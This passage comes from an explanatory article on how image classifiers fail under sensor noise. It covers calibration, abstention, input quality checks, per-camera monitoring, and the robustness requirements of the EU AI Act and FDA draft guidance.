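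Errors on the same kind of image can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Classifier A misses 5 of them and raises 40 false alarms, while classifier B misses 15 and raises 20 false alarms. B is more accurate, at 96.5% against 95.5%. But if missing a patient is as bad as ten false alarms, B's errors are as bad as 170 false alarms and A's are only as bad as 90.

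Corrupted images also tend to occur together. Suppose a company runs 100 cameras that send 1,000 images each, and one of them has a scratched lens. Only 1% of the images are corrupted, so by the formula, with the ResNet-50 figures, the ordinary network is the better choice. Noise training would lose 198 correct labels at the 99 healthy cameras and gain 48 at the faulty one. With the ordinary network, overall accuracy falls from 76.1% to 75.8%, which few people would notice on a dashboard, but accuracy at the faulty camera falls to about 42%.

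Repeated photographs don't help much here. If the company photographs every parcel three times and the errors are independent, all three labels are wrong for about 1.4% of parcels at a healthy camera and 19% at the faulty one. The faulty camera's true figure is probably higher, because the same scratch affects all three pictures. Setting a minimum for the worst camera, such as 70% accuracy at every site, would catch a problem that doesn't show in the company-wide average.

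### Silent failure

A camera that becomes grainy can go unrepaired for longer than one that breaks completely, because it keeps sending images and the classifier keeps returning labels in the usual format. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when the process is highly automated. Users may also be less likely to notice a decline when the device predicts what will happen to a patient, because other staff may handle the follow-up.

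Two classifiers with equal accuracy can carry very different risks, because an error that may need only a second look if a person spots it immediately can do far more damage if nobody discovers it for months. The most obvious warning signal is the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label, but this signal is useful only if confidence falls when accuracy does.

### Calibration

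A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts *N* test images into groups *B*<sub>*s*</sub> of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_s)-\text{confidence}(B_s)\bigr|$$

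For example, a classifier labels 60 images with an average confidence of 95% and gets 57 right, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is zero. It labels another 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 20 right, a gap of 20 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the images gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. On a test with ten equally common categories, a classifier that gives each category a probability of 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. The measured error also depends on how the tester groups the predictions.

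Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw scores *z* by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two categories and scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88% for *T* = 1 and 73% for *T* = 2. Changing *T* doesn't affect which score is highest, so the label stays the same. Developers choose *T* on a set of validation images, which are usually clean.

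Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether temperature scaling still works on corrupted images. They applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error rose significantly under stronger corruption. It uses a single *T* chosen on clean images, which does not adjust to the corruption in each new image.

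Ensembles did best. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start from different random parameters. These networks often disagree on unfamiliar images, which lowers the average confidence. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong corruption, so extra size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

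These results are for networks from 2019, and two later studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) proposes recalibrating a trained network on copies of the validation images with increasing amounts of one known corruption. This lowered calibration error on several kinds of unfamiliar data without retraining.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks with real dataset shifts, including new mammography scanners and different tissue stains. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles of the fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. The models also differed in architecture, so the comparison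 does not show why pretraining helped.

For a single model, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set was the most effective measure. The researchers used photographs of textures, even for medical classifiers. In ensembles, the same step worsened the trade-off between calibration on shifted images and on ordinary ones. Improving calibration under shift often worsened calibration on ordinary images, much as improving robustness sometimes reduces accuracy on clean images.

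### Abstaining when confidence is low

A classifier can abstain by passing an image to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the classifier keeps 700 of 1,000 clean images, of which it labels 665 correctly. On 1,000 noisy images, it keeps 400 and labels 280 correctly. Abstention removes many of the difficult images in both cases, but accuracy on the images it keeps still falls from 95% to 70%, and the number of errors rises from 35 to 120. Staff also have to examine 600 images instead of 300, all from the same camera and possibly all on the same day.

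With two categories, temperature scaling divides the scores by *T*, which changes every confidence value but leaves the images in the same order. A rule that passes on the tenth of the images with the lowest confidence therefore selects the same ones as before. Improving the selection requires a method that changes the order, such as an ensemble. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles were also more accurate than an ordinary network on the images they labelled with high confidence.

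A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low will still make errors when its confidence is high. When Ovadia and colleagues tested handwritten-digit classifiers on images from a completely different dataset, most methods still assigned high confidence to some digit, so many of these answers would have passed a confidence threshold.

### Checking image quality

A quality check rejects images that are too dark, blurred or noisy before they reach the classifier. This can catch images that the classifier would misclassify with high confidence. A simple noise check compares neighbouring pixels in a smooth area. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of σ√2, so a standard deviation of 0.14 in the differences, on a 0–1 scale, suggests that σ is about 0.1.

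Neighbouring pixels in a noise-free picture of gravel or carpet differ as much as those in a noisy picture, so the check may reject a good picture. Accepting a bad picture is probably more dangerous. Many cameras smooth away grain before they save an image, which can also remove fine texture that the classifier needs. The check then measures very little noise and accepts the picture. A slide with an unfamiliar tint would also pass, because it is sharp, bright and free of grain.

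A useful limit on image noise has to be based on the classifier's own errors. A developer can add increasing amounts of noise to labelled images from the intended camera, find the level at which accuracy becomes unacceptable, and reject images noisier than that. How pleasant an image looks to people can be a poor predictor of the classifier's accuracy, as in the ImageNet-ES experiments. Rejecting images also has drawbacks, such as the extra appointments in the Thai clinics.

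### Monitoring the inputs

Some changes are too small to notice in one image but can be detected across hundreds. Monitoring compares statistics of recent images, such as average brightness or high-frequency energy, with those of a reference period. Suppose the high-frequency energy of a camera's images has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A single image with a value of 12 is unremarkable. The average of 100 images has a standard deviation of 0.4, so an alarm set three of these smaller standard deviations above the mean goes off at 11.2. If a fault raises the camera's mean to 12, the next batch of 100 will trigger the alarm about 98% of the time.

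Pooling images from many cameras can hide a fault in one of them. If the company averages 100 images from each of its 100 cameras, the faulty camera raises the overall mean by just 0.02, half the standard deviation of the pooled average, so the alarm would almost certainly not go off. Monitoring each camera separately solves this, but 100 separate alarms will produce more false alarms than one.

Input monitoring can't detect a change that its statistics don't measure. For example, a monitor that tracks only brightness and grain may miss a laboratory's change of stain. Monitoring also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as a new wall colour behind the objects. It needs a batch of images to detect a change, so it doesn't catch the first errors after a fault.

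Measuring whether accuracy has fallen requires correct labels, which are expensive. With 100 labelled images and a usual accuracy of 95%, chance moves the measured accuracy by about two points. Such a sample would often reveal a fall to 90%, but usually not a fall to 93%. It is sensible to use the input statistics, which need no labels, to choose which cameras people should check by hand.

An alarm also needs a planned response. Staff can clean the lens, switch to manual inspection or return to an older camera. Adjusting the network at test time can recover some accuracy automatically, but it changes the system the developer tested, so the adjusted version needs its own evaluation.

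### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

European law requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be robust. An image classifier can be high-risk because of its use, for example in law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The main requirement, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that high-risk systems have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.

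Sensor noise fits best under the fourth paragraph, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It suggests technical redundancy through backup or fail-safe plans, which could include a second camera or a handover to a person. Adversarial perturbations come under the fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity. A provider with a good defence against attacks could therefore still fall short on ordinary sensor noise.

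Article 15 specifies no noise test or accuracy threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The word "appropriate" allows the standard to vary by use, which is reasonable because the consequences of errors vary so much. However, providers have no definite target, and regulators have no obvious point at which a score on grainy images is too low.

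Technical standards could supply more detail, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites this delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. It postpones the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026.

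Many older classifiers may stay outside these rules for longer. The amended Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A hospital or company that buys an existing classifier can't assume that anyone has tested it against Article 15.

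### US guidance on medical devices

The most relevant American document is the draft guidance in which the FDA warns about unnoticed decline in performance. The agency issued it in January 2025 and marks it as non-binding and not for implementation. It was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

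Under the draft, manufacturers should assess how robust a model is to reasonably foreseeable changes in its input data and conditions of use, to the extent the risk justifies it. Grain from a dim room or a new scanner seems to qualify. Manufacturers should also describe any quality checks on the input, explain how they chose thresholds and calibrated the output, and report results separately for subgroups, including clinical sites and image-acquisition equipment (such as camera brand). Separate results can reveal poor performance on one camera that a good average would hide.

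However, the subgroups can be small, because the draft calls for only a reasonable number of patients in each one unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If a classifier is right on all 20 images from one camera brand, its true error rate for that brand could still be as high as 14%.

According to the draft, a monitoring plan may cover shifts in input data, damage in the data pipeline and changes in patients or users. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for devices cleared through its 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device, but it can make a plan a condition of approval for other devices. Separate rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These reports help only after someone recognises that the device was involved, which is difficult when it fails silently.

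*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on planned updates. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance how it will change the AI and test those changes. Such a plan could suit a classifier that needs retraining whenever hospitals introduce new scanners.

The draft's sections on validation and monitoring do not specify a noise test or a minimum accuracy either. Manufacturers are asked to set success criteria before a study begins and justify them clinically, so they have to propose the minimum themselves. Suppose a manufacturer promises an error rate below 5% at a given noise level. The smallest test that could support this claim with 95% confidence uses 59 independent images and allows no errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 3% would pass that test only one time in six, even though it meets the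 promise, so a fair test needs several hundred images at each noise level and for each type of camera.
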